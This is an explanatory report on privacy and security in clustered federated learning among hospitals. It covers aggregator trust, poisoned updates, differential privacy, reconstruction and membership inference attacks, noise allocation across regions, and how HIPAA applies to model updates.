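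The table leaves out the super-node, which sees its members' updates before adding noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow members to elect the super-node from among themselves, and an elected hospital can be as curious as any other. If B1 and B3 elected B2, they would send their updates to the managers they had most reason to keep them from. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that a curious super-node can reconstruct training data perfectly under some conditions, such as when a client trains on one image at a time. Electing a different member every round would not help, because each would see the others' updates when its turn came.

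They use secure aggregation within the zone, which hides individual updates from the super-node and took between 2 and 30 seconds per round in their tests. This weakens the claim that such clusters have trust built in, because if members need cryptography to protect them from their aggregator, they are trusting it only to run the protocol and add the noise.

The paper also reports a test of how well a curious client could reconstruct another client's images. The copies were reportedly poorest when clients added the noise and somewhat better when super-nodes did. The paper treats higher scores as better copies, but LPIPS, the measure it names, normally gives higher scores to images that look less alike, so the result is weak evidence for either arrangement.

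### Splitting updates among hospitals

In a 2022 study of tissue images by Hosseini and colleagues, hospitals split their models among the members of their cluster, without adding noise or using a regional aggregator. The researchers tested the method on slides of two kinds of lung cancer from six sources, each with 110 to 267 slides, and ran every experiment five times.

| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy at any source |
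|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, no protection | 76.65% | 68.18% |
| Splitting within clusters | 76.16% | 68.88% |
| Noise added to each model | 70.33% | 64.87% |

Splitting should not affect accuracy, because the server still recovers the exact average. Accuracy fell from 73.33 to 68.88 per cent at one source and rose from 85.46 to 87.20 per cent at another, but these differences probably come from random variation in training, which makes small gaps between methods hard to interpret.

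The comparison with noise is also uneven. The researchers chose the noise level based on how much accuracy they were willing to lose, and did not report an $\varepsilon$. Noise also limits what the final model reveals, whereas splitting protects only the updates on their way to the server.

Splitting depends on the behaviour of the other members, because each portion a member receives is a scaled copy of a neighbour's model. *Privacy of federated QR decomposition using additive secure multiparty computation* (2022) describes the standard method, which uses random portions that wrap round at a large prime and reveal nothing individually. With either method, two members of a three-hospital cluster can recover the third's model if the server helps them. The standard method also assumes that members follow the protocol and do not drop out.

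### Poisoned updates and shared passwords

These protections limit what others can learn from an update, but none of them ensures that the update is genuine. Rajabi and Toorani state that their system does not protect against malicious clients, poisoning or backdoors, which make a model fail on cases the attacker chooses. Their notary can confirm that the server added up what the hospitals sent, but a false update would also pass this check.

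Suppose an intruder at B2 sends +20 when the true update is +2.0. With nine equal sites, the shared model's prediction rises by an extra 18 ÷ 9 = 2 days in one round. B2's owner gains nothing from this and may not know about it. An honest mistake can do similar damage. If B1 starts recording stays in hours instead of days, its average goes from 5 to 120 and its update from +1.0 to +58.5.

A limit on the size of updates would help, but under secure aggregation someone has to enforce the limit without seeing the updates. In Rajabi and Toorani's system, each client shrinks its own update before masking it, and an intruder who controls the client can skip that step. Noise added for privacy can also make false updates harder to spot. Rangwala and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that uses this noise to hide poisoning.

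Wainakh and colleagues recognised this conflict between hiding updates and checking them, and proposed that higher layers of the hierarchy should inspect each group's average. If a central aggregator suspected a group, it could exclude that group and warn its server, which could then run more intensive checks on the members. In the nine-site federation, this would also exclude updates from B1 and B3 while system B looked for the problem at B2. A careful attacker could also keep the false update small enough for the cluster's average to look normal.

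Common ownership gives hospitals less reason to sabotage one another, but it can make a break-in worse. An intruder with an administrator account at system A's central IT department could read the patient records at A1 to A4 and use each hospital's valid certificate to send false updates. If the research office's aggregator is on the same network, the intruder could also read A5's updates, even though A5 has separate machines.

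A known defence is to take the median of the updates instead of their average, so that a few extreme values have little effect. The aggregator must be able to see the individual updates, and most of them must come from honest sites. Suppose the central server receives all nine updates directly. If an intruder controls A1 to A4, five honest sites remain, and the median stays within the range of their updates. Once system A moves A5 onto the central department's machines, the same stolen account gives the intruder control of five of the nine sites, which is enough to set the median.

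## What updates reveal and how much a cluster conceals

Even if every site is honest and nobody breaks in, an update can reveal a single record, information about a patient with records at several hospitals, or a fact about a whole hospital, such as how common a diagnosis is there. Designers who use differential privacy choose one of these as the unit to protect, and the guarantee may offer little protection for the other two.

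### One record, one patient, one hospital

Suppose a patient has ten records in the nine-site federation: six admissions at A1, three at B2 and one visit to the municipal clinic.

| Unit of privacy | What the noise hides | What may remain visible |
|---|---|---|
| One record | Whether the data includes a particular admission | That the patient is in the data; how common the diagnosis is at A1 |
| One patient | All ten records | How common the diagnosis is at A1 |
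| One hospital | Everything A1 holds, including the six admissions | The patient's history across A1, B2 and the clinic |

A differential privacy guarantee for single records protects a patient less the more records that patient has. When $\delta$ is zero, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 57 per cent sure that a particular admission is in the data. If the patient has ten records, $\varepsilon$ for all of them together is 3, and the attacker can become up to 95 per cent sure that the patient is in the data.

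When $\delta$ is not zero, it also grows with the size of the group, and holding it fixed makes $\varepsilon$ grow much faster. In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated this effect for a typical training run with an $\varepsilon$ of 2.85 for one record. For 32 records, multiplying by 32 would give 91, but their conversion gave 2,100. These are upper limits, and the real leakage may be far smaller, but an $\varepsilon$ of 2,100 provides no meaningful guarantee.

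A federation could cap the number of records per patient, but it would then discard data from the people who are admitted most often. Kato and colleagues limit each patient's influence instead:

1. Each hospital trains a separate copy of the model on each patient's records.
2. It shrinks the resulting update if it exceeds a fixed size $C$.
3. It multiplies the update by a weight. One patient's weights at all the hospitals add up to 1.
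4. It adds up the weighted updates of all its patients, adds its share of the noise and sends the result through secure aggregation.

The patient with ten records could have weights of 0.6 at A1, 0.3 at B2 and 0.1 at the clinic. The patient can change the total by at most $C$, however many records they have, so the noise only has to mask a change of that size. A cryptographic protocol computes the weights without revealing to any hospital or the server how many records a patient has elsewhere. On several real datasets, the method gave a better balance of accuracy and patient-level privacy than capping records or adding noise to whole hospital updates. However, it requires a separate round of training for every patient.

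The method requires the hospitals to match their patients beforehand, so that each person has the same identifier everywhere. It also assumes that nobody colludes, which Kato and colleagues consider reasonable because silos are socially separate institutions. That reason does not apply to an organisational cluster such as System B, whose three hospitals share an IT department. Hospitals in one system may also be the most likely to share patients.

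*Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) studies attacks that try to find out which clients hold a given person's data. If one of the clients is a psychiatric hospital, discovering that it holds someone's data reveals sensitive information about that person, even if the attacker learns nothing else.

Hiding each patient's contribution doesn't hide facts about the hospital. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on surgical patients from three Chinese hospitals. One hospital contributed 24 training cases, all from patients with sepsis. Replacing one patient could lower the number of sepsis cases to 23, and noise that hides a change this small would still leave it obvious that nearly all the cases were septic. Anyone who then learned that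 a certain person was among the 24 would also know the diagnosis. The researchers published these counts, so nothing leaked here, but the example shows how a fact about an organisation can expose its patients.

*FRIDA* (2024) describes attacks that estimate how a client's records divide among the labels, which in a diagnostic model are diagnoses. The attacks use only the last layer of the client's update, the previous shared model and the number of records.

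### Leakage in genetic and clinical data

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) measured how well an attacker could tell who had taken part in a lupus study. The data recorded gene activity in 11 types of immune cell from 261 blood donors. Each site looked for patterns of gene activity that vary from person to person across several cell types. It sent its ten strongest patterns to a coordinator, which merged them with the other sites' patterns.

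The attack works because the patterns fit the people whose data shaped them slightly better than they fit outsiders. The attacker measures how much of a person's gene data the patterns fail to explain, and guesses that the person was in the study if this remainder is small. The researchers scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random participant above a random outsider, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

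| What the attacker sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Each site's own patterns, without secure aggregation | 0.906 |
| Only the merged patterns, with secure aggregation | 0.609 |
| A table of similarities between donors | 1.000 |

The last row concerns vertical federation, where sites hold different cell types from the same donors. The coordinator needs the table of similarities to link the sites' data, and the table identifies participants perfectly unless cryptography hides it. If the coordinator sees only the final patterns, the AUC falls to 0.609 again.

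Small sites leaked the most. Without secure aggregation, the attack's AUC rose from 0.61 for sites with 130 donors to 0.98 for sites with 20, because patterns drawn from a few people closely reflect those people's data. A site with 130 donors was about as safe on its own as the merged result. This suggests that the number of people behind a visible result matters more than the number of institutions, and that a regional aggregator helps small clinics most. One of the three real sites in the paper's COVID-19 data had only 11 donors, although the researchers did not run the attack there.

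The measurements are limited because the lupus sites were artificial divisions of one dataset, and Faes and colleagues tried only one standard attack and modelled secure aggregation without running the cryptography. The merged patterns also revealed information that secure aggregation cannot hide. A classifier could predict ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and sex with 0.65 from donors' scores on these patterns. Differential privacy could limit what the patterns reveal about each donor, but with so few donors, the noise destroyed the patterns at any useful setting. The researchers expect differential privacy to become realistic with about 1,000 donors or more.

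*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) reports a similar dilemma from a 2025 NIST exercise. Four clients used genetic data from soybean plants to predict seed coat colour. The attacker, a dishonest server helped by one client, had to work out which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

| Noise | Records the attacker assigned correctly | Accuracy of the shared model |
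|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | About 93% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 38% | 80–85% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 25% | 16–47% |

Random guessing would score about 26 per cent in the second column and 25 per cent in the third. An $\varepsilon$ of 200 gives no meaningful formal protection, yet it made the attack noticeably less successful. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 stopped the attack but also stopped the model from learning reliably. The averages don't show all of the risk at $\varepsilon = 200$. For one client, the attack identified 4 of its 13 training records while wrongly flagging at most one of 103 others.

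This was an unusually favourable case for an attacker. The dataset had few plants but 125,767 gene variants for each, and the attacked models had trained on their data 100 times, all of which encourages memorising. Bertoli measured the shared model's accuracy in a separate simulation with less local training per round.

In the sepsis study, adding noise made predictions for real patients much worse. The federated model's AUC fell from 0.89 without noise to 0.79 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 0.64 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Even these values of $\varepsilon$ are not dependable guarantees, because the study calibrated its noise to the size of each update rather than to a fixed worst case.

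Tian and colleagues also conclude that an attacker could not reconstruct patient data from the model's parameters, but their evidence is weak. The error they report is the difference between the attacker's estimated probability of sepsis and the true diagnosis, so it does not measure whether the attacker could recover a patient's other details. The average error was 0.23 without noise. Guessing "no sepsis" for every patient would have given an average error of about 0.3, so the attacker may well have learned something.

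### When an attacker can rebuild an image

Researchers have studied reconstruction most closely for images. The attacker starts with an image of random pixels, calculates the update it would produce, and keeps adjusting the image until its update matches the real one. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tests when this attack works for an honest-but-curious server. The tests made the attack easy by giving the server the correct labels and individual updates after a single training step.

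| Model and images behind the update | Could the attacker recover a recognisable picture? |
|---|---|
| Swin-T, a modern image classifier, one image | Partly |
| Swin-T, two images | No |
| Four other modern classifiers, one image | No |
| Three object detectors in normal training, one image | No |
| An older classifier, ResNet-18, that rescales signals before each filter, 16 small images | Yes |
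| ResNet-18 with the rescaling after each filter, 16 small images | No |

The attack on Swin-T failed when the update came from two images instead of one, because many pairs of images can produce nearly the same update. Whether the attack worked on ResNet-18 depended on the order of two operations inside the model, so a federation cannot judge the risk from a model's size or age. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is unlikely for modern models in their usual configurations.

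That conclusion is little reassurance for hospitals. The researchers warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the setups they found vulnerable. They tested each setup on a single target and did not test tables of patient data. They describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used such tables to predict readmissions after heart failure. The privacy authority found that the model's parameters might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended.

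Their tests also excluded attackers who already have a good idea of what the pictures look like. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, gave the attacker an image generator trained on similar pictures. The clients fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, a popular way to save computing power that also gives an attacker less information. However, the server chose the model's design and added trainable parameters that record where each patch of the image belongs. On small photographs, the attacker's squared error per pixel was about a tenth of what it was without the server's added parameters.

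The main tests again used one image and one training step, and none of the images were medical. The researchers report that the advantage persisted with more images and several steps. They call the server honest but curious because it openly follows the training procedure, even though it designed a model that leaks. A hospital that inspects training code before it runs, as Fed-BioMed allows, would also have to inspect the model's design.

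Longer local training makes it harder to reconstruct training data from an update, but attacks on such updates are improving. *NL-SME* (2025) estimates how the model changed during local training and reconstructs small benchmark images more accurately than an earlier method.

### How much a region hides

An attacker who cannot reconstruct a single scan may still be able to estimate how many of a hospital's patients have a certain diagnosis. Rangwala and colleagues analyse how well a hierarchy of aggregators conceals such facts. Each site adds noise to its own update, and the regional aggregator passes on only the sum of the updates. The combined noise from all the region's sites then hides each site's update from an observer above the region, such as the company that runs the central server.

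A larger region therefore hides its members better, provided that no member dominates it. The exposure ratio of region $r$ measures this:

$$\rho_r = \frac{(w_{\text{largest}})^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_m^2},$$

where $w_1$ to $w_m$ are the weights of the region's $m$ sites in the shared average and $w_{\text{largest}}$ is the largest of them. A site on its own has a ratio of 1, and in a region of $m$ equal sites the ratio is $1/m$. If a large hospital shares a region with two clinics that each have an eighth of its patients, the ratio is 64 ÷ (64 + 1 + 1) = 0.97. The hospital is then almost as exposed as if it were alone.

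Federations usually have every site add the same amount of noise. Because that amount has to be enough for the most exposed site, the other sites add more than they need. Rangwala and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed total amount of noise among sites so that the worst-protected site gets the best possible protection. In the simplest case, each site adds noise with a variance proportional to its region's exposure ratio.

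In the nine-site federation, the sites have equal weights and are divided into regions of five, three and one. In the table, the variance that the clinic needs is set to 1.

| Region | Exposure ratio | Variance per site, same for all | Variance per site, reallocated | Region's total, same for all | Region's total, reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (5 sites) | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 5 | 1 |
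| System B (3 sites) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clinic (1 site) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All nine sites | | | | 9 | 3 |

The share of the noise variance that a federation saves is

$$1 - \frac{\bar\rho}{\rho_{\max}},$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest exposure ratio and $\bar\rho$ is the average, with each region counted in proportion to the sum of its squared weights. For the nine sites, the average is (5 × 1/5 + 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1) ÷ 9 = 3/9, so the saving is 1 − 3/9, or 67 per cent. The standard deviation of the total noise falls from 3.0 to 1.7. That is as low as when the regional aggregators added the noise themselves, but now no site has to rely on an aggregator to add it.

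### Who gives up protection

The saving comes from sites that had more protection than the target required. Rangwala and colleagues give a formula for silo-level $\varepsilon$. The next table applies it to the nine sites over ten rounds, with the clinic's $\varepsilon$ at 0.99. Lower values mean better protection.

| Sites | $\varepsilon$ against the central server, same noise for all | $\varepsilon$ against the central server, reallocated | $\varepsilon$ against own regional aggregator, same noise for all | $\varepsilon$ against own regional aggregator, reallocated |
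|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.40 |
| B1–B3 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.81 |
| Clinic | 0.99 | 0.99 | None | None |

System A's research office sees each hospital's update before adding them up, so the neighbours' noise does not hide an individual update from it. After reallocation, A1's update reaches the office with one fifth of the noise variance that the clinic adds. All nine sites get the same improved model, but System A's hospitals lose protection against both observers while the clinic loses none. A5, which has its own IT staff and may have doubts about the research office, would have good reason to object.

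Secure aggregation within each region removes much of this objection. The regional aggregator then sees only the total, and every site's $\varepsilon$ against it returns to 0.99. If the masks cancel only across all nine sites, a total variance of 1 is enough to hide everybody, whichever sites add it, so the federation gains nothing by reallocating noise.

Allowing for collusion reduces the saving, because the other members have to add more noise to make up for the colluders' share. If the federation plans for one colluder in each system, each of system A's hospitals adds noise with a variance of 1/4 and each of system B's adds 1/2. The total for all nine sites is then 3.75, and the saving falls to 58 per cent. If two of system B's three hospitals collude, the third is as exposed as the clinic.

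### From less noise to a better model

Rangwala and colleagues tested the allocation with 96 simulated sites, ten rounds and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.99 for the most exposed site. The models sorted either photographs or news articles into two classes. Accuracy without noise was 97.2 per cent for photographs and 93.8 per cent for articles.

| Relative sizes of the regions | Noise variance saved | Photographs: same noise → reallocated | Articles: same noise → reallocated |
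|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal regions | 0% | 82.9% → 82.9% | 75.8% → 75.8% |
| 6 : 6 : 6 : 3 : 3 | 37.5% | 79.8% → 84.1% | 73.5% → 77.3% |
| 15 : 5 : 2 : 1 : 1 | 79.2% | 69.5% → 84.3% | 65.2% → 77.4% |

The largest gain was 14.84 percentage points, for photographs in the most unequal regions. Equal regions gained exactly nothing, as the analysis had predicted. When the researchers gave the reduced noise to the wrong regions and then raised the noise until every site met the target, accuracy was lower than with equal noise. The gain therefore comes from matching noise to exposure, not simply from varying it.

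A hospital federation might gain much less. The paper's sites trained only a small final layer on top of a finished model. When the researchers trained a whole network with about 500,000 parameters, noise at this level left it no better than guessing. Noise also has a larger effect with fewer sites. By the paper's scaling rule, nine equal sites would have about 3.3 times as much noise, relative to what the model learns, as 96 would. Under these conditions, both allocations might produce a useless model.

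The saving also depends on how the sites are distributed. The formula gives a saving of 88 per cent for a consortium whose six countries have 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 sites, and 14.4 per cent for a public collection of skin images from six clinical sites in four regions. The standard deviation of the noise falls by about two thirds in the first case and by only 7 or 8 per cent in the second.

Unequal site sizes explain much of the difference. The 88 per cent figure assumes that all 50 sites hold equal amounts of data, because the source gives only the number of sites in each country. With variations in size typical of seven medical datasets, the saving falls to between 44 and 66 per cent. The clinical figure uses real sizes and corresponds to a region of three sites with 9,930, 3,163 and 2,691 records. The largest site dominates, and the exposure ratio is 0.85 instead of the 0.33 that three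 equal sites would have. A university hospital surrounded by small clinics would have a similar imbalance, so savings in hospital systems are likely to be nearer the lower figure.

### What the neighbours' data reveal

Noise can hide only what a site itself sends. If about 20 per cent of the patients at each of A1 to A4 have diabetes, the share at A5 is probably similar, so someone who knows the first four figures can make a good guess without seeing any update from A5. Rangwala and colleagues call this information the lateral floor, because A5 cannot reduce what an observer could know below that level, however much noise it adds.

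Their limit on what an observer can learn has a separate term for it:

$$I(p_i; \hat p_i) \le \min\{H(p_i),\; T\, m_i + \ell_i\} .$$

Here $p_i$ is the true share of site $i$'s records in a sensitive class, $\hat p_i$ is the observer's estimate, and $I$ is the information the estimate gives about $p_i$. $H(p_i)$ is the observer's initial uncertainty about $p_i$. The updates can reveal at most $m_i$ in each of the $T$ rounds, and $\ell_i$ is what the other sites' data reveal. More noise reduces $m_i$ but does not change $\ell_i$.

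In the photograph experiment, the initial uncertainty was 2.23 nats (a unit of information), equivalent to choosing among about nine equally likely values. The neighbours' data could remove up to 0.85 nats, leaving about four values. The site's own updates could remove at most another 0.03 nats, so at this level of noise, an observer with access to the neighbours' data could learn far more from that data than from the updates. An observer who sees only noisy regional totals would know less about the neighbours, so 0.85 nats is an upper limit on what the central server could learn from their data.

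The first neighbour contributes about two thirds of what all the neighbours together can reveal, and the total differs little between groups of 20 and 50 members. Enlarging an established cluster therefore hides each update better and makes its members only slightly easier to guess from one another. But larger regions have higher floors, so they need a little more noise than the simple rule allows. Accounting for this extra noise reduces the six-country consortium's saving from 88 to 83.2 per cent.

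These figures depend on how alike the sites in a region are, which the federation has to estimate. Rangwala and colleagues advise assuming the strongest plausible similarity, because the federation still meets its target if the estimate is too high. If the estimate is too low, an observer may learn more than the target allows, by exactly the amount of the error.

Their model also ties similarity to the region, so a site that is alone in its region has a floor of zero. That floor would be wrong for the municipal clinic if its patients live in the same streets as system A's. Statistical clusters group the sites that are easiest to predict from one another. Leaving the federation would not help the clinic, because anyone with system A's figures could make the same guess even if the clinic had never joined.

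## How HIPAA draws the boundaries in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations, in Parts 160 and 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover information that could identify a person. The Privacy Rule governs who may use this information and why, and the Security Rule governs how they must protect it in electronic form. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces both. These rules protect patients, not hospitals, so they do not address a hospital's wish to hide its average length of stay from its neighbours.

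### Who and what the rules cover

Three definitions in eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, part of the online federal code, determine whether HIPAA applies.

- A covered entity is a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts health data between formats, or a care provider that sends health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims.
- A business associate is an outside person or company that handles protected health information on a covered entity's behalf, for example to analyse data. Its subcontractors count too if they handle the information.
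- Protected health information concerns a person's health, care or payment for care, and either identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so.

Sharing this information outside the entity that holds it is a disclosure, and sharing it inside is a use. Both need a permitted purpose. A covered entity may use patient information for treatment, payment and its own "health care operations", which include quality improvement and business planning (eCFR, *§ 164.501 Definitions*). Separate conditions apply to research, defined as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A model that helps one hospital plan its beds would probably count as operations, while a study of what predicts long stays in general would be research.

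### Hospital systems

System A in the fictional federation is one legal entity and therefore one covered entity. When A1 sends an update to the system's research office, any patient information in it stays inside the entity, so the transfer is a use under HIPAA. A5 has its own IT staff, but that does not make it a separate covered entity. However, eCFR's *§ 164.514 Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures* requires system A to identify which employees need patient information for their work and to make reasonable efforts to give only those employees access.

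System B's three hospitals are separate companies, so a transfer of patient information from B1 to B2 is a disclosure. They can change this by designating themselves an affiliated covered entity, which eCFR's *§ 164.105 Organizational requirements* allows for separate covered entities under common ownership or control. The Privacy Rule then treats the three as one entity. They must record the designation and keep the record for at least six years.

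The required connection can be weak. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General Provisions* (2020), common ownership requires only a 5 per cent stake, and common control means the power to significantly influence another entity's policies. Two hospitals could apparently qualify if the same investor holds 5 per cent of each, even if rivals own the rest. A legal grouping is therefore poor evidence that its members trust one another.

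System B's parent company cannot join the affiliated entity if it only owns and administers hospitals, because every member must itself be a covered entity. Its IT department handles patient records for the three hospitals, which makes the parent their business associate.

Hospitals with different owners can form an organized health care arrangement. This may be a clinically integrated setting where patients typically receive care from several providers, or a system whose members present themselves to the public as a joint arrangement and work together on activities such as assessing the quality of one another's care. The members remain separate entities, but eCFR's *§ 164.506 Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment* permits them to disclose patient information to one another for the arrangement's operations.

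Without an arrangement, one covered entity can disclose information for another's quality work only if both have or had a relationship with the patient. B1 could share the records of patients B2 also treated, but not those of patients only B1 has seen. Training a model together is not enough to make system A and the municipal clinic an organized arrangement, which requires either a joint public identity and joint activities or integrated care.

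### A city with a clinic, a school office and a police department

A city is usually one legal entity, and only some of its work is health care. If its clinic files insurance claims electronically, the whole city is a covered entity unless it designates itself a hybrid entity. To do so, it lists the parts that perform health functions as its health care component, and most of the Privacy Rule then applies only to them.

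*Should a Local Government Be a HIPAA Hybrid Entity?* (Coates' Canons, University of North Carolina School of Government, 2015) describes what can happen when a city has not designated itself a hybrid entity. Health forms from a parks department's summer camp become protected information, and if a thief takes a counsellor's bag with the forms inside, the city has a HIPAA breach.

| Part of the city | With a hybrid designation | Without one |
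|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Covered | Covered |
| School office's education records | Not protected health information | Not protected health information |
| Police department's health information about residents | Outside the rule | Covered |
| IT staff who run the clinic's machines | Covered for that work | Covered |

In a hybrid city, the clinic must treat the police department as a separate legal entity, so the police get no easier access to patient records than another city's police would. If the clinic would need a patient's authorization to share information with an outsider, it also needs authorization to share it with a part of the city outside the health care component (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). If the city had not designated a health care component, a transfer to the police would be an internal use, but it would still need a permitted purpose.

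The school's education records fall under a different federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), and HIPAA's definition of protected health information excludes them. Suppose the city wants to combine the clinic's diagnoses with the school's attendance records to predict which pupils will miss lessons because of asthma. In this vertical federation, the clinic would reveal which pupils are its patients unless the method for matching pupils conceals it. Revealing this is a disclosure even if no diagnosis leaves the clinic. The city would also have to satisfy FERPA for the school's records.

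A hybrid city must include in its health care component any office that would be a business associate if it were a separate company. Coates' Canons gives the example of a county finance office that handles billing for the health department. The same reasoning applies to the IT staff who run the clinic's machines. A technician who works for both the clinic and the police may not use the clinic's information for police work in ways the Privacy Rule prohibits. If the city's IT department aggregated model updates from both, the same employee would be handling updates from inside and outside the health care component.

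Hospital systems can draw a similar line around research. HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures* explains that the Privacy Rule applies to everyone who works for a covered entity that has not become a hybrid, including researchers. If system A became a hybrid entity and left its research office outside the health care component, sending patient information to that office would become a disclosure, even though the people and computers would be the same.

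### Whether an update is protected health information

These restrictions apply to an update only if it is protected health information, and no official guidance appears to settle whether it is. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* deals mainly with patient records and does not discuss model parameters or federated learning.

One of its examples supports treating updates as unprotected. A report that gives only the average age of a health plan's members, 45, is not protected information because nobody could reasonably use it to identify a member. The aggregator could calculate Hospital C's average stay of nine days from the hospital's update, but that average seems equally harmless to individual patients.

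But protected information under the guidance also includes an indication that a named person was treated at a certain clinic, which a successful membership inference attack can reveal. Comparing two averages that are harmless on their own can also expose a patient. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients with an average stay of 4 days, then adds one patient and reports an average of 4.046 days. The total rises from 4,000 days to about 4,050, so the new patient stayed about 50 days. A nurse who knows who went home that day could name the patient.

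Some updates therefore probably fall under HIPAA and others do not, depending on the size and design of the model and on what the recipient already knows. A hospital that wants to treat its updates as de-identified can use one of two methods, safe harbor or expert determination.

Under safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, medical record numbers and everything except the year in dates related to a patient. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. An update has no name field to delete, so the practical approach is to remove the identifiers from the records before training. Otherwise, the update of a simple text model could reveal a patient's surname.

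HHS also bars parts and derivatives of the listed identifiers, such as initials, and generally requires hospitals to remove codes derived from patient information. A model update is probably not such a code, because it usually combines many patients' records rather than labelling one, though a strict reader could argue otherwise.

Under the actual-knowledge condition, a hospital that never tests the security of its own updates may find it easier to claim compliance than one that does. HHS says that knowing about published re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge, but being told that the recipient has a working method does. A hospital can therefore read about reconstruction attacks and still rely on safe harbor, but it probably cannot if it attacks its own updates and identifies a patient.

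Expert determination suits updates better because it depends on the risk of identification rather than a list of identifiers. Someone with suitable statistical experience must determine and document that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could use an update, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical limit on the risk. The expert could consider secure aggregation, noise and a contract that forbids re-identification, but would have to decide which value of $\varepsilon$ is low enough.

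The result also depends on who receives the update. An update from B1 might pass if only an outside company receives it but fail if B2 does, because B2 has records of some of the same patients. The expert would also have to consider the rounds together, since HHS warns that separate releases must not make people identifiable when combined. Some experts put a time limit on their findings because computing power and outside data change, and a long-running federation would have good reason to do the same.

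The choice of de-identification method also affects how hospitals can use encoded identifiers to look for duplicate patients, as in Rajabi and Toorani's optional step. Codes made without a secret key do not meet the safe harbor standard. An expert can approve codes made with a secret key, provided that nobody gives the recipient the key.

### Legal routes for a federation

When updates may still identify patients, a federation can disclose those updates for research if each patient authorizes it. An institutional review board, which oversees research on people, or a privacy board can also waive the authorization. One board's waiver can satisfy HIPAA, whether the board belongs to the hospital or the researcher or is independent. Nine sites might therefore rely on one decision, although each could still insist on its own review.

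The University of Oregon lists some of the conditions for a waiver. The project must pose no more than minimal risk to privacy, and it must have plans to protect identifiers and destroy them as soon as the research allows, as well as written assurances against improper reuse. Keeping records in place helps a project meet these conditions, but a model that has memorised a patient's details may keep them after the hospital deletes its training files.

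Hospitals may disclose a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations without patient authorization or a waiver. A limited data set is patient information without 16 kinds of direct identifiers, but it can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that names who may use the data and forbids identifying or contacting patients. This option may suit a model of seasonal admissions better than safe harbor, which removes the dates the model needs. Regulators wrote the provision for data sets, and HHS has not confirmed that a model update can be treated as one.

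Several covered entities can hire the same business associate to perform data aggregation, which the regulation defines as combining their protected information for analyses that relate to their health care operations. An outside company that averages updates to help nine sites plan their beds would fit this definition fairly well. It could not keep the updates to improve its own products, because HHS says business associates may not use the information for independent purposes, except for their own proper management and administration.

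The aggregator also sends back the shared model. If that model still contains identifiable information about B1's patients, giving it to system A may be another disclosure, and B1's contract with the aggregator does not automatically make that disclosure lawful. The federation would then need either a permitted basis for this step too or a model that meets the de-identification standard.

Sites must also limit most disclosures to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This favours sending model updates instead of records, and perhaps using secure aggregation.

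### When the aggregator needs an agreement

The same calculation can require different paperwork depending on who performs it and why. The table assumes that the updates may be protected health information and that the federation has a permitted purpose for sharing them.

| Aggregator | Agreement that HIPAA requires |
|---|---|
| System A's research office, inside the covered entity | None |
| System B's parent company, acting for its hospitals | Business associate agreement |
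| City IT staff inside the clinic's health care component | None |
| A hospital acting for an organized health care arrangement's joint operations | None |
| An outside company acting for the sites' operations | Business associate agreement |
| A researcher with patient authorization or a waiver | None |
| A researcher who receives a limited data set | Data use agreement |

HIPAA does not require an agreement with an aggregator that receives only de-identified updates, although the sites may want one. If a business associate receives only a limited data set for an operations task, a data use agreement is enough, according to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

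HHS exempts companies that only carry information, such as the postal service and its electronic equivalents. An aggregator that adds up masked updates does more than carry them, so it may not qualify for the exemption even if it cannot read them.

In *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises hospitals to ensure that business associate agreements explicitly permit each planned flow of patient data, including access by subcontractors and hosting providers. It also advises them to avoid or limit training on protected information unless the model runs in a closed environment developed by or for the covered entity. A federation could fit that description if its members keep the shared model to themselves, but not if it publishes the model.

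### Matching safeguards to risk

An agreement assigns responsibilities but does not prevent leakage. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026), by staff of Oregon Health & Science University and NVIDIA, proposes that academic medical centres rate a project's data and model separately before choosing safeguards.

Data is high-risk if it includes protected health information, genomic data or rare conditions, and low-risk if it is aggregated or synthetic. Large language models and tools that affect patient care are high-risk, while decision trees and models used for retrospective research are low-risk.

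| Data risk | Model risk | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Full review, closely vetted administrators, and homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both |
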